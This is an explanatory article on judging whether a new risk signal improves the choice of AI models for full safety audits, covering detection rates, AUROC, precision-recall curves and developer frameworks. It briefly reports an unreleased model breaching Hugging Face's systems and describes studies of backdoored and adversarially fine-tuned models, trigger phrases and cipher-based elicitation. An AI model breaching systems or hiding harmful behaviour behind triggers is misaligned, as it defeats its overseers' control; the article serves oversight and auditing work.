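# How to judge whether a new risk signal improves the choice of AI models to audit

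## How a cheap signal decides which AI models get a full audit

An audit of an AI model is a thorough, expensive examination of whether the model is hazardous. A hazardous model might, for instance, give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, or work covertly against its own developer. Auditors may bring in outside experts to try to elicit dangerous behavior, commission laboratory studies, or spend months studying the model's training records. Most organizations can't do this for every model they have, so they use risk signals, which are cheap measurements that bear on whether a model is hazardous, to decide which models to audit. The most familiar risk signals are automated capability tests. Others come from probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, and from screening the data a model was trained on.

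To evaluate a new signal, auditors need to know whether adding it to the existing risk score improves the choice of models to audit. Most of the tools for testing this come from medicine, where researchers face the same problem when a new blood test might improve an existing risk score for heart disease.

A recent arrangement gives a rough idea of how much work a thorough audit takes. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months. The team will look at several models and at OpenAI's safeguards, so this figure covers more than one audit. But an organization that put the same amount of work into each of 1,000 models would need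 2,000 person-years.

### From score to audit to action

The selection process has two stages. In the first, every model gets a score. "Model" here includes checkpoints (copies saved during training) and fine-tuned versions (copies trained further for a particular use), so there can be many models to score. The score combines the available signals, ideally into an estimated probability that the model is hazardous. A model whose score passes a set threshold is flagged, which means it will be sent to audit.

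The audit is the second stage. If the auditors find the model hazardous, the developer may add safeguards, restrict access, delay the release or stop training. If they find it sound, development continues. It also continues for models below the threshold, which no one has examined closely.

In this simple version, the score affects safety only by putting a model above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 10%, models scoring 2% and 9% both go without a full audit, and models scoring 11% and 80% both get one. A signal can therefore make the scores more accurate without changing which models are audited.

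### The four outcomes and the rates built on them

Suppose that an organization screens 1,000 models, of which 50 are hazardous and 950 are sound. The prevalence, which is the share of screened models that are hazardous, is 5%. Suppose also that audits are always correct and that we know which of the 1,000 models are hazardous. Real organizations lack that knowledge because they learn little about the models they do not audit. Later sections use this same invented example to explain other measures.

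The rule now in use, the old rule, flags 150 models. Of these, 30 are hazardous (correct flags) and 120 are sound (false flags). Among the 850 models without a flag there are 20 hazardous ones, the missed models, and 830 sound ones that the organization was right to leave alone. Three rates summarize the result:

- The detection rate is the share of hazardous models that receive a flag: 30/50, or 60%. Other names for it are sensitivity, recall and the true positive rate.
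- The false-flag rate is the share of sound models that receive a flag: 120/950, or 12.6%. Statisticians call it the false positive rate.
- The yield is the share of flagged models that are hazardous: 30/150, or 20%. Machine-learning researchers call it precision, and medical researchers the positive predictive value.

It is easy to confuse the false-flag rate with the share of flags that are false. Under the old rule only about one sound model in eight goes to audit, yet four audits in five find nothing, because there are 19 sound models for every hazardous one. With *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false-flag rate and *p* for the prevalence, the relation is:

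yield = *d* × *p* / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

If the detection and false-flag rates stay the same but only 1% of models are hazardous, the yield drops from 20% to about 4.6%, or roughly one hazardous model per 22 audits. If 20% of models are hazardous, the yield is about 54%. Two organizations' yields are therefore a poor guide to which has the better signal, unless hazardous models are about equally common among the models they screen.

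The remaining basic property is calibration. A score is calibrated if the stated risks match the observed frequencies, so that 10% of the models given a 10% risk are hazardous. One crude check is to add up the stated risks of all 1,000 models. If 50 of them are hazardous, the sum should be about 50. If it is 100, the score overstates the risk by a factor of two on average. Such a score may still rank the models correctly, since doubling every probability does not change their order. But with the audit threshold fixed at 10%, the organization will unintentionally pay to audit models whose real risk is only 5%.

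### How developers choose what to examine

Companies that build the most capable models describe roughly similar processes in their published safety policies, though with much more human judgment between the signal and the audit. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated to version 3.1 in April, defines critical capability levels at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, in areas such as cyberattack or chemical and biological weapons. Whatever the cheap measurements show, Google gives a new frontier model a full examination, called a "critical capability assessment", before its first external release. It allows exceptions for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

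Google's selection begins with the later versions of a model. Staff first ask whether a version has meaningful new capabilities, or performs materially better, compared with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment. They judge this from the model's provenance, its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its results on general benchmarks. They then ask whether the change could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the model's risks, and may run light-weight versions of the company's "early warning evaluations", including automated benchmarks, to check that the model is still below the critical levels. The version gets another full assessment only if the answer to both questions is yes.

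Using two filters in a row reduces the number of audits, but a hazardous version is audited only if both filters flag it. If each filter catches 90% of hazardous versions and their errors are independent, the two together catch 81%. These numbers are illustrative, since Google's framework gives no error rates for these two steps, but the drop is a reason to measure the detection rate for both filters together rather than for just one.

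Google also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, to leave time to react before a model becomes dangerous. These thresholds may draw on expert assessments and need not be numerical cutoffs on a test. When a model reaches one, Google examines how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and prepares a response. If the model is far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, Google may update the alert threshold. It may also adjust the thresholds, or test more often, if progress is so fast that the safety buffer no longer seems adequate. Setting an alert threshold further below the critical level widens the buffer but presumably produces more false flags.

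OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates cheap from costly evidence more explicitly. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests that measure proxies for a dangerous capability. Each has an "indicative threshold", a performance level set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached one of the framework's two capability thresholds, High and Critical. "Deep dives" are the costlier evidence: red-teaming by human experts, consultations, laboratory studies of biological risk, or third-party assessments. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by the outside commentator ailabwatch, describes the scalable evaluations as cheap and the deep dives as rigorous and less frequent. OpenAI says in both the framework and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it pairs the two because it now improves its models more often and needs tests that can keep up. It also wants the deep dives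 to validate the scalable evaluations, so its audits also serve to check the signal.

Every model that the framework covers goes through the scalable evaluations before deployment. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The panel can conclude that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards, conclude that it has not crossed one, or ask for a deep dive because it needs more evidence. A high score therefore does not automatically lead to an audit. This makes a new signal harder to judge, because nobody can say for certain which models the panel would have sent to audit in response to it. An evaluator would need either a fixed rule that approximates the panel's decisions or a record of what the panel decided with and without the signal.

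Not every version gets a score. OpenAI's framework covers deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. Versions that OpenAI fine-tunes or distills (trains as a smaller copy) from a model below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. A hazardous version that these rules exclude before scoring is a missed model, just like one with a low score, but it will not appear in any table of scores.

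OpenAI writes that it wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall", which in the terms above means a high yield and a high detection rate. For any one signal, moving the threshold to raise one usually lowers the other. The detection rate probably deserves more weight in the first stage, because an audit can correct a false flag but a missed model doesn't get audited. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, describes some of its evaluations in a similar way. A low score on one of these tests is evidence that the model is still below the next threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has crossed it. OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

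OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the evaluation results for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, the first to launch under the current version of the framework, and found both below the High threshold in all three areas that the company tracks. By contrast, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It gathered more evidence, ran additional evaluations, and on September 1 designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra*.

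OpenAI acted before it had that result. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company required monitoring whenever Astra ran with tools from August 7, and that by August 18 many Astra workloads were on hold until they met stricter security rules. If Astra had turned out to be below the threshold, the false flag would have caused those delays as well as the extra evaluations.

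The August 18 post also describes a system that starts with checks that use little computing power and moves to more intensive ones, but it screens a model's activity instead of whole models. Classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff receive an alert and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used by the monitored activity. Because the first stage runs constantly, the computing power it uses is not negligible, and a new signal at that stage would also have to be useful enough to justify the computing power it needs.

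### Legal triggers, and audits that no signal sets off

Legislators use a cruder first filter, the amount of computation used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) has high-impact capabilities, which bring it under the Act's rules for systemic risk. A provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. OpenAI uses the legal definitions to decide which models its Frontier Governance Framework covers, but its Preparedness Framework does not depend on a compute threshold.

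Compute is an attractive signal because a developer can estimate it before training starts, without running a test. But it captures improvement after the main training run poorly. OpenAI says one reason for its scalable evaluations is that models now sometimes improve without major new training runs. A compute filter would treat the versions before and after such an improvement almost the same.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily use to show compliance with the Act, adds finer trigger points. Providers define these in advance, for example by elapsed time, training compute or stage of development, and run lighter evaluations when a model reaches one. They do the full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. They must return to it if they have grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the risks no longer holds, a condition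 similar to the second of Google's two questions.

Other examinations happen on a set date or when a project reaches a certain stage. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the recurring features of developers' policies. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need an update. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities, which adds a signal to the schedule. Illinois' SB 315 is closer to a pure schedule, with audits every year.

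OpenAI's practice has moved in the same direction. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and said the company was working on a framework to codify this. By November, a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* traces the four outside assessments signed that month partly to OpenAI's commitments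 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. METR's share of the work centers on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

If every model gets an audit anyway, a new signal cannot improve the selection, but it might still help decide which model to examine first, or how deeply. Auditing models regardless of their score is the most direct way to find out how many hazardous models the score misses, because it includes models that the score would have passed over.

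### Comparing the old score with the old score plus the new signal

When a score is used to choose which models get a full audit, the right comparison is between the score in use (the old score) and a score that combines it with the new signal (the new score). Developers of a signal often report how well it separates hazardous from sound models by itself. That doesn't show how much the signal adds to the old score, which nobody proposes to discard.

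Suppose a new probe, used alone, picks out 28 of the 50 hazardous models in the example, nearly as many as the old rule's 30. If all 28 are among those 30, the probe adds no detections. Now suppose a screen of the training data picks out only ten hazardous models, but the old rule misses six of them. The data screen is a much better addition than the probe, even though it is much weaker when used alone. Overlap like the probe's is likely to be common because cheap signals tend to track the same thing. Models trained with more compute generally do better on general benchmarks, and often on automated tests of dangerous knowledge too.

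A fair comparison applies the old and new scores to the same models. The new score should be refitted with all the signals together, because adding a signal may change how much weight the old ones deserve. The evaluator then checks which models' audit status changes. With an audit threshold of 10%, a model whose estimated risk rises from 30% to 60% would have been audited anyway, and one that rises from 2% to 7% is still not audited. The selection changes only when a model crosses the threshold, such as by going from 8% to 12%. Summaries of ranking such as the AUROC, the chance that a random hazardous model scores above a random sound one, also reflect many movements that don't cross the threshold.

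In the invented example, the new rule flags 196 models, of which 36 are hazardous and 160 sound.

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Models flagged | 150 | 196 |
| Hazardous models flagged | 30 | 36 |
| Sound models flagged (false flags) | 120 | 160 |
| Hazardous models not flagged (missed) | 20 | 14 |
| Sound models not flagged | 830 | 790 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 72% |
| False-flag rate | 12.6% | 16.8% |
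| Yield | 20% | 18.4% |

The detection rate has improved and the other two rates have become worse. The organization does 46 more audits and finds six more hazardous models, a yield of 13%. That is far more than the one or so it would expect to find by auditing 46 models at random from the 850 that the old rule left alone. But the new signal may not account for all six, because the organization could also have reached 196 audits by lowering the threshold on the old score, and would probably have caught some of them that way.

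Six is also a net figure. The new rule may have caught more than six additional hazardous models while missing some that the old rule caught, but the totals in the table don't show whether it did.

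## Measures of how well a signal ranks models

Evaluators compare how the old and new scores rank the models to find out whether the new signal adds anything that lowering the threshold on the old score would not. The ranking determines which models score above each possible threshold.

### Drawing a ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-flag rate at every threshold. Suppose eight models, listed from the highest score to the lowest, are hazardous, sound, hazardous, sound, sound, hazardous, sound and sound. A threshold above the highest score flags no models, so both rates are zero and the curve starts in the bottom left corner.

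The threshold then moves down past one model at a time. Flagging one of the three hazardous models raises the detection rate by a third, which moves the curve up by that amount. Flagging one of the five sound models raises the false-flag rate by a fifth, which moves the curve to the right by that amount. After four models, the detection rate is 67% and the false-flag rate is 40%. When all eight have a flag, both rates are 100% and the curve ends in the top right corner. If a hazardous and a sound model have the same score, the threshold passes both at once and the curve rises diagonally.

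A perfect score produces a curve that goes straight up the left side and then across the top. An uninformative score produces, on average, a diagonal line from the bottom left corner to the top right.

The AUROC is the area under the curve, as a fraction of the whole square. In the small example, each sound model adds a vertical strip one fifth wide, whose height is the share of hazardous models that rank above that sound model. The heights are 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, which gives an area of 11/15, or 0.73. Counting pairs gives the same number, since the hazardous model has the higher score in 11 of the 15 possible pairs of a hazardous model and a sound one. The area therefore equals the chance that a random hazardous model scores above a random sound one, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 0.5 for a score with no information and 1 for a perfect score.

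In the larger example with 1,000 models, the old rule is one point on the old score's curve, at a false-flag rate of 12.6% and a detection rate of 60%. The new rule is a point on a different curve, at 16.8% and 72%. To separate the effect of the new signal from that of doing 46 more audits, we need the rest of the old score's curve, past its 150th audit.

A common assumption is that the scores of hazardous models and the scores of sound models follow two bell curves of the same width. Under that assumption, the two points imply an AUROC of about 0.84 for the old score and 0.86 for the new one, and 196 audits chosen by the old score would find about 34 hazardous models. So roughly four of the six extra detections would come from doing more audits, and about two from the better ranking.

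### What a rise in AUROC means for detection

The example has 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one hazardous and one sound model. When the AUROC rises from 0.84 to 0.86, the score puts 950 more of these pairs in the right order. Those 950 pairs can come from anywhere in the ranking.

If six of the missed models each move up past about 158 sound models and into the top 150, the organization finds six more hazardous models with the same number of audits. If instead all 20 missed models each move up past 47 or 48 sound models but none reaches the top 150, the AUROC rises by the same amount and the organization audits no additional hazardous models. The organization could even find fewer hazardous models in its 150 audits while the AUROC rises, if a few drop just below the cutoff and others climb from the bottom of the ranking to the middle.

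Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove an identity that makes this exact. Take the detection rate at every possible audit budget, from no models to all of them, and average it with equal weight on each budget. With *p* for the prevalence:

average detection rate = *p*/2 + (1 − *p*) × AUROC

The proof begins with the share of models audited, which equals *p* times the detection rate plus (1 − *p*) times the false-flag rate. As the budget grows, each small increase in it therefore has a part that goes to hazardous models and a part that goes to sound ones. The average splits in the same way. The hazardous part averages the detection rate over its own rise from 0 to 1, which gives 1/2 for any score. The sound part averages the detection rate over the rise in the false-flag rate, which is the area under the ROC curve. Weighting the two parts by *p* and 1 − *p* gives the formula.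 (For a finite number of models *N* there is a small extra term, 1/(2*N*), which is 0.05 percentage points in the example.)

At a prevalence of 5%, an AUROC of 0.84 corresponds to an average detection rate of 82.3%, and an AUROC of 0.86 to 84.2%. The maximum is 97.5%, because finding 50 hazardous models takes at least 50 audits, even with a perfect score.

The 1.9-point rise in AUROC is an equally weighted average over budgets from 0 to 1,000 audits, so budgets of up to 200 audits get only a fifth of the weight. The change in detection at 150 audits could be larger or smaller. If the bell-curve assumption holds, 150 audits with the new score would catch 32 or 33 hazardous models instead of 30. Without that assumption, the AUROC is not enough to calculate the number.

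Gulati and Wunder also point out that the detection rate determines how much risk remains. When prevalence and the number of audits are the same for both scores, the score with the higher detection rate always leaves fewer hazardous models unaudited. An evaluator who reports both a higher detection rate and a lower share of hazardous models among the unaudited ones is therefore reporting the same result twice. Under the old rule, that share is 2.4%, or 20 of 850 unaudited models.

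### Cases where the higher AUROC finds less

When the ROC curves of two scores cross, the score with the higher AUROC is worse at some budgets. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) gives an example. In the study, AI coding agents repeatedly improved a program that predicts whether a flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The paper takes two of the resulting predictors, with AUROCs of 0.7695 and 0.7471, and calculates how many positive cases each would catch for a team that sees a million cases a month, of which 1% are positive.

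| Cases reviewed per month | Caught by the predictor with AUROC 0.7695 | Caught by the predictor with AUROC 0.7471 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 562 | 603 |
| 20,000 | 1,351 | 1,287 |
| 100,000 | 3,714 | 3,462 |

The predictor with the higher AUROC catches 41 fewer cases at the smallest capacity and 252 more at the largest. The researchers call the table illustrative because late flights made up half of their test data and they rescaled the results to a rate of 1%. They also chose the two predictors using the same data they scored them on. But that data contained a million flights, so the change in which predictor catches more is unlikely to be noise. The change happens somewhere between reviewing 0.5% and 2% of cases. An organization that audits 15% of its models would be well past that point if its scores followed the same pattern, but the point can differ for other pairs of scores.

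Gulati and Wunder found a similar case when they compared two scores for deciding which of a language model's answers a person should review. The selection problem is the same, although the items are answers to math problems rather than whole models. Three open models solved problems from the standard collections GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), then judged their own answers. The first score, called the "judge", was the probability that the model gave to "yes" rather than "no" when asked if its answer was correct. The second came from a probe that the researchers trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activity during the same judging step.

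| Model and test | Share of answers wrong | AUROC, judge | AUROC, probe | Errors caught when reviewing 5%, judge | Errors caught when reviewing 5%, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 0.848 | 0.879 | 26.3% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 0.873 | 0.858 | 30.8% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 0.697 | 0.813 | 12.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 0.822 | 0.914 | 20.0% | 25.4% |
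| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 0.848 | 0.888 | 15.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 0.696 | 0.865 | 8.0% | 10.1% |

The probe caught more errors than the judge in all six settings, by between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points. In the Qwen2.5 setting on GSM8K, its AUROC was 0.015 lower than the judge's, a difference small enough to be chance (95% interval −0.048 to +0.017). AUROC therefore gave no reason to prefer the probe, even though it caught 9.3 points more of the errors at a 5% budget. The averaging identity implies that the probe did worse than the judge at some larger budgets in this sample, because its average over all budgets was about 1.4 points lower. At a 20% budget, Gulati and Wunder could no longer distinguish the two.

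In the Llama setting on MATH, by contrast, the probe's lead in AUROC is the largest of the six, at 0.169, but it catches only 2.1 percentage points more of the errors. About half of the answers were wrong, so reviewing 5% of them could catch at most 10.1% of the errors, and the probe reached that maximum. A large gain in AUROC can't help much at a small budget if hazards are so common that reviewers find one nearly every time anyway. With 5% or less of their models hazardous, most organizations will be closer to the GSM8K settings of Gemma and Qwen2.5, where there was more room to improve.

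A probe for hazardous models may not bring the same gains, for two reasons. Gulati and Wunder compared the probe with the judge, rather than the judge with a combination of the two, so their results don't show how much the probe would add to a score already in use. They also trained the probe on thousands of answers known to be right or wrong, and no organization has thousands of audited models. When they trained a probe on one collection of problems and used it to score the other, its AUROC was 0.040 to 0.270 lower than that of a probe trained on the collection being scored. In five of six such tests, it was also lower than the judge's.

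### Looking only at low false-flag rates

If an organization will never have the audit budgets that most of the ROC curve covers, it can use the partial AUROC, which is the area under the curve over a limited range of false-flag rates. With 150 audits and 950 sound models, that range could be 0 to 15.8%, because the false-flag rate can't exceed 15.8% even if every audit goes to a sound model. Dividing the partial AUROC by the width of the range gives the average detection rate over that range.

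Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, advise against using the partial AUROC. They argue that the range of false-flag rates can't be chosen on a sound basis, because the rate worth tolerating depends on the prevalence and on the detection rate that comes with it. They also note that the partial area loses the AUROC's simple meaning as a share of pairs. Their first objection is weaker for audits than for medicine, because audit capacity limits false flags. But an organization that knows its capacity can count the hazardous models among its top 150 under each score instead of averaging over a range.

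Researchers who build detectors often report a single point on the curve instead, such as the detection rate at a 1% false-flag rate. That detection rate can be low even when the AUROC is high. One probe tested in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%.

### Screening fine-tuned models with an AI agent

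*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes the closest test to the audit problem, because its agent scores whole fine-tuned models. Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. A malicious customer can use fine-tuning to remove the model's safeguards, even with training examples that each look harmless. The agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, investigates a fine-tuned model and gives it a risk score from 0 to 10. A simple investigation takes a few minutes and costs about $1, so although Egler and colleagues call each investigation an audit, it is closer to a cheap risk signal that could be used to choose which models get a full audit.

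The researchers tested the agent on 13 fine-tuned models, eight adversarial and five benign. Two of the adversarial models dropped their safeguards when given a particular system prompt, and two produced harmful answers in a code they had learned in training. One was trained on a dataset in which only 1% of the examples were malicious. Another was trained on insecure computer code, which can make a model misbehave more broadly, and a variant showed this behavior only when given a trigger phrase. The last was trained on number sequences written by a misaligned model. The benign models' training data included general instructions, protein data, Kashmiri text and insecure code written for teaching.

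Egler and colleagues gave the agent nine sets of tools and ran it 20 times on every model with each set, for a total of 160 runs on adversarial models and 100 on benign ones per set. The table gives the detection rate at three false-flag rates, all measured over runs.

| Tools available to the agent | Detection at 0% false flags | At 1% | At 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
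| Questions to the model | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Questions and training data | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Questions, training data and benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Questions, training data and tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Questions, training data and data summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
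| Questions, training data, tailored benchmark and data summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of the previous row, plus Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

The "tailored" benchmark lets the agent adapt the test questions to a suspected attack, for example by writing them in the code the model learned. Other AI models write the summary after reading the whole training set. With this summary, the agent caught the attack hidden in 1% of the data. Python helps mainly with encoding and decoding.

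The last two sets of tools both have an AUROC of 0.811, but at a 1% false-flag rate one detects 4.2% of adversarial runs and the other detects 56.2%. The set with the highest AUROC, 0.865, detects 47.7% at that rate, so choosing by AUROC would lose 8.5 percentage points of detection. At a 0% false-flag rate, however, the set with the highest AUROC detects 45.3%, while the full set of tools detects 6.2%.

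These large swings also show how fragile the figures are. With 100 benign runs, a 1% false-flag rate means one run. For the agent with all its tools, allowing that one false flag lowers the threshold to 9 and raises detection from 6.2% to 56.2%, because about half of the adversarial runs have scores between the two thresholds. If one or two more benign runs had scored 9, a threshold of 9 would have exceeded the 1% limit, and the agent might have looked about as poor as the version without Python.

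The 100 benign runs also involve only five models, and if the agent misreads a benign model once, it is likely to do so again. The false-flag rate therefore depends heavily on which benign models the researchers happened to include. For example, the agent gave high scores to the model trained on protein data because it mistook the data for false medical information. Some of its other suspicions had a basis. Benign fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and the agent got a harmful answer from one benign model by writing the request in a simple cipher.

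In the extreme case, the agent either always flags a given sound model or never does. Five sound models in a row would then pass without a flag 5% of the time, even if the agent flagged 45% of all sound models. To rule out a false-flag rate above 1% with the same 95% confidence, the researchers would need to test 299 sound models and get no false flags. Real runs on the same model vary, so 100 runs give somewhat more information than five models would in that extreme case, but they still can't establish a 1% rate for the next customer's model.

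The study gives much better evidence that AUROC and detection at a low false-flag rate can diverge than for any particular detection rate. In another example, a second agent read the reports of ten runs and gave a final score, using only questions and training data. This raised the AUROC from 0.788 to 0.843 and detection without any false flags from 5.6% to 49.4%.

### Precision-recall curves

A false-flag rate of 1% can mean few wasted audits or many, depending on how rare hazardous models are. A precision-recall curve accounts for this by plotting the yield (precision) against the detection rate (recall). Researchers usually summarize the curve by the area under it, or by a close approximation called average precision. Average precision is the mean of the yields at each hazardous model, going down the ranking. In the ranking of eight models above, those yields are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, so the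 average precision is 0.72.

Replacing each sound model in that ranking with ten sound models leaves the AUROC at 0.73, because the same share of pairs is in the right order. But the three yields become 1/1, 2/12 and 3/33, and the average precision falls to 0.42. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test suite for systems that detect unusual conditions, draws the same distinction between AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve. A score with no information has an AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence, but the area under its precision-recall curve is about equal to the prevalence, which is 0.05 in the example with 1,000 models.

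For tools that predict violent crime with an AUROC of about 0.70, *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives a yield of about 70% at a prevalence of 50% and about 10% at a prevalence of 3%.

Many machine-learning researchers prefer precision-recall curves for rare events, because a ROC curve can look good even when most flags are false. Gulati and Wunder provide some support for this preference. Their probe had a higher average precision than the judge in all six settings, including the one where its AUROC was lower. Average precision gives more weight to the top of the ranking, so it often better reflects how a signal performs when the audit budget is small.

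Van Calster and colleagues disagree with this preference. They argue that the area under a precision-recall curve has no clear interpretation, mixes the quality of the ranking with the prevalence, and leaves out the sound cases that a score correctly leaves unflagged. They say it is usually lower than the AUROC for rare events because it measures something different, not because the AUROC is an overestimate. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early cancer in the esophagus, cites an analysis by McDermott and colleagues that found neither area preferable in every case. It adds that neither area shows how much work false positives cause.

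For audits, the curve is more useful than the area under it. An organization can read off the yield at the detection rate it expects to reach, and since each flag leads to an audit, it can work out how many audits it will do for each hazardous model found. This yield applies in practice only if hazardous models are about as common there as in the test, which is rarely true when the test set was deliberately assembled. With all its tools and a threshold of 9, the agent that Egler and colleagues built flagged about 90 adversarial runs and one benign run, a yield of 99%. If its detection and false-alarm rates held in a population where 5% of models are hazardous, the yield would be 75%. At a prevalence of 1%, it would be 36%.

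### Why a strong old score gains less AUROC

Medical researchers have often been disappointed by how little a promising new marker raises the AUROC. According to *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, a statistically significant marker may not raise it much, especially when the existing score is already good. In a worked example from *Alternative Performance Measures for Prediction Models*, a new marker independent of the old score raises the AUROC only from 0.822 to 0.841.

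The bell-curve assumption helps explain this. Let *δ* be the distance between the average scores of hazardous and sound models, measured in standard deviations. Gulati and Wunder prove that in this case

AUROC = Φ(*δ*/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Suppose that a new signal separates the two groups by a distance *d*, and that it is independent of the old score among hazardous models and among sound ones. The best combination of the two then separates the groups by √(*δ*² + *d*²), as in Pythagoras' theorem. When *δ* is already large, adding *d* lengthens the distance only slightly. The function Φ also flattens out as it approaches 1, so each further increase in distance adds less to the AUROC.

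Take a signal with *d* = 0.65, which has an AUROC of 0.68 when used alone, and add it to three different old scores:

| AUROC of old score | AUROC with the signal | Detection at a 5% false-flag rate, old score | Detection with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 10% | 18% |
| 0.84 | 0.86 | 41% | 46% |
| 0.95 | 0.956 | 75% | 78% |

The gain in AUROC shrinks from 0.10 to 0.006, a factor of about 16, while the gain in detection shrinks only from about 8 percentage points to 3. With a strong old score, a rise of 0.006 in AUROC may look negligible even though the signal would catch another 3% of the hazardous models at the same false-flag rate. If those models are dangerous enough, catching them could easily justify a cheap test.

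The new signal also provides the same amount of evidence about an individual model in all three cases. Suppose a certain result is three times as common among hazardous models as among sound ones, whatever their old score. That result triples the odds that a model is hazardous. This raises a model with an 8% risk above an audit threshold of 10%, but not a model with a 1% risk.

This also means evaluators shouldn't compare AUROC gains across organizations. A signal that adds 0.05 to one developer's weak score isn't necessarily better than one that adds 0.01 to another's strong score.

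### When AUROC is a good choice

Despite these problems, AUROC is often the most practical measure to start with, because evaluators can calculate it before anyone has agreed on a threshold, the number of audits, or how much weight to give a false flag. For example, a developer with 20 candidate signals can use it to drop the weakest ones early.

AUROC also doesn't depend on prevalence, so a test set can contain a much larger share of hazardous models than the real population. This helps AI audits considerably, because researchers can create hazardous models on purpose but can't easily find out how common they are in practice. The hazardous models in the test still have to resemble real ones. If researchers build crude, easily detected attacks and real attackers are more careful, the AUROC will be too high at any prevalence. The choice of sound models matters just as much, as the protein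 model showed.

Van Calster and colleagues reject the claim that AUROC is misleading for rare events. They recommend reporting it in most studies, along with a calibration check, a plot of the estimated risks, and a measure of usefulness such as net benefit, which weighs correct flags against false ones. But they write that no AUROC value is high enough by itself to show that a score is useful.

AUROC also makes good use of small samples. With ten hazardous and 190 sound models, the detection rate at a fixed threshold changes by ten percentage points whenever one hazardous model crosses it. AUROC uses all 1,900 pairs of one hazardous and one sound model, so it changes more smoothly and also reflects improvements away from the threshold. But these pairs reuse the same ten hazardous models, so they provide much less information than 1,900 independent comparisons would. AUROC would still be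 uncertain by several hundredths, which is more than the gain from 0.84 to 0.86 in the example.

The argument for AUROC is strongest when an organization doesn't know how many audits it can do. If every budget from zero to all models were equally likely, the averaging identity would make AUROC the right way to compare two scores on the same models. More realistically, an organization might expect to do between 100 and 200 audits, and it could average the detection rate over just that range.

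Evaluators can also safely use AUROC to choose between two scores if one ROC curve is above the other everywhere, because the score with the higher curve then catches more hazardous models at every budget. They have to look at the curves to check this, since they can't rule out a crossing from the AUROC alone. If the curves cross and the capacity is known, evaluators should choose the score that catches more hazardous models at that capacity.

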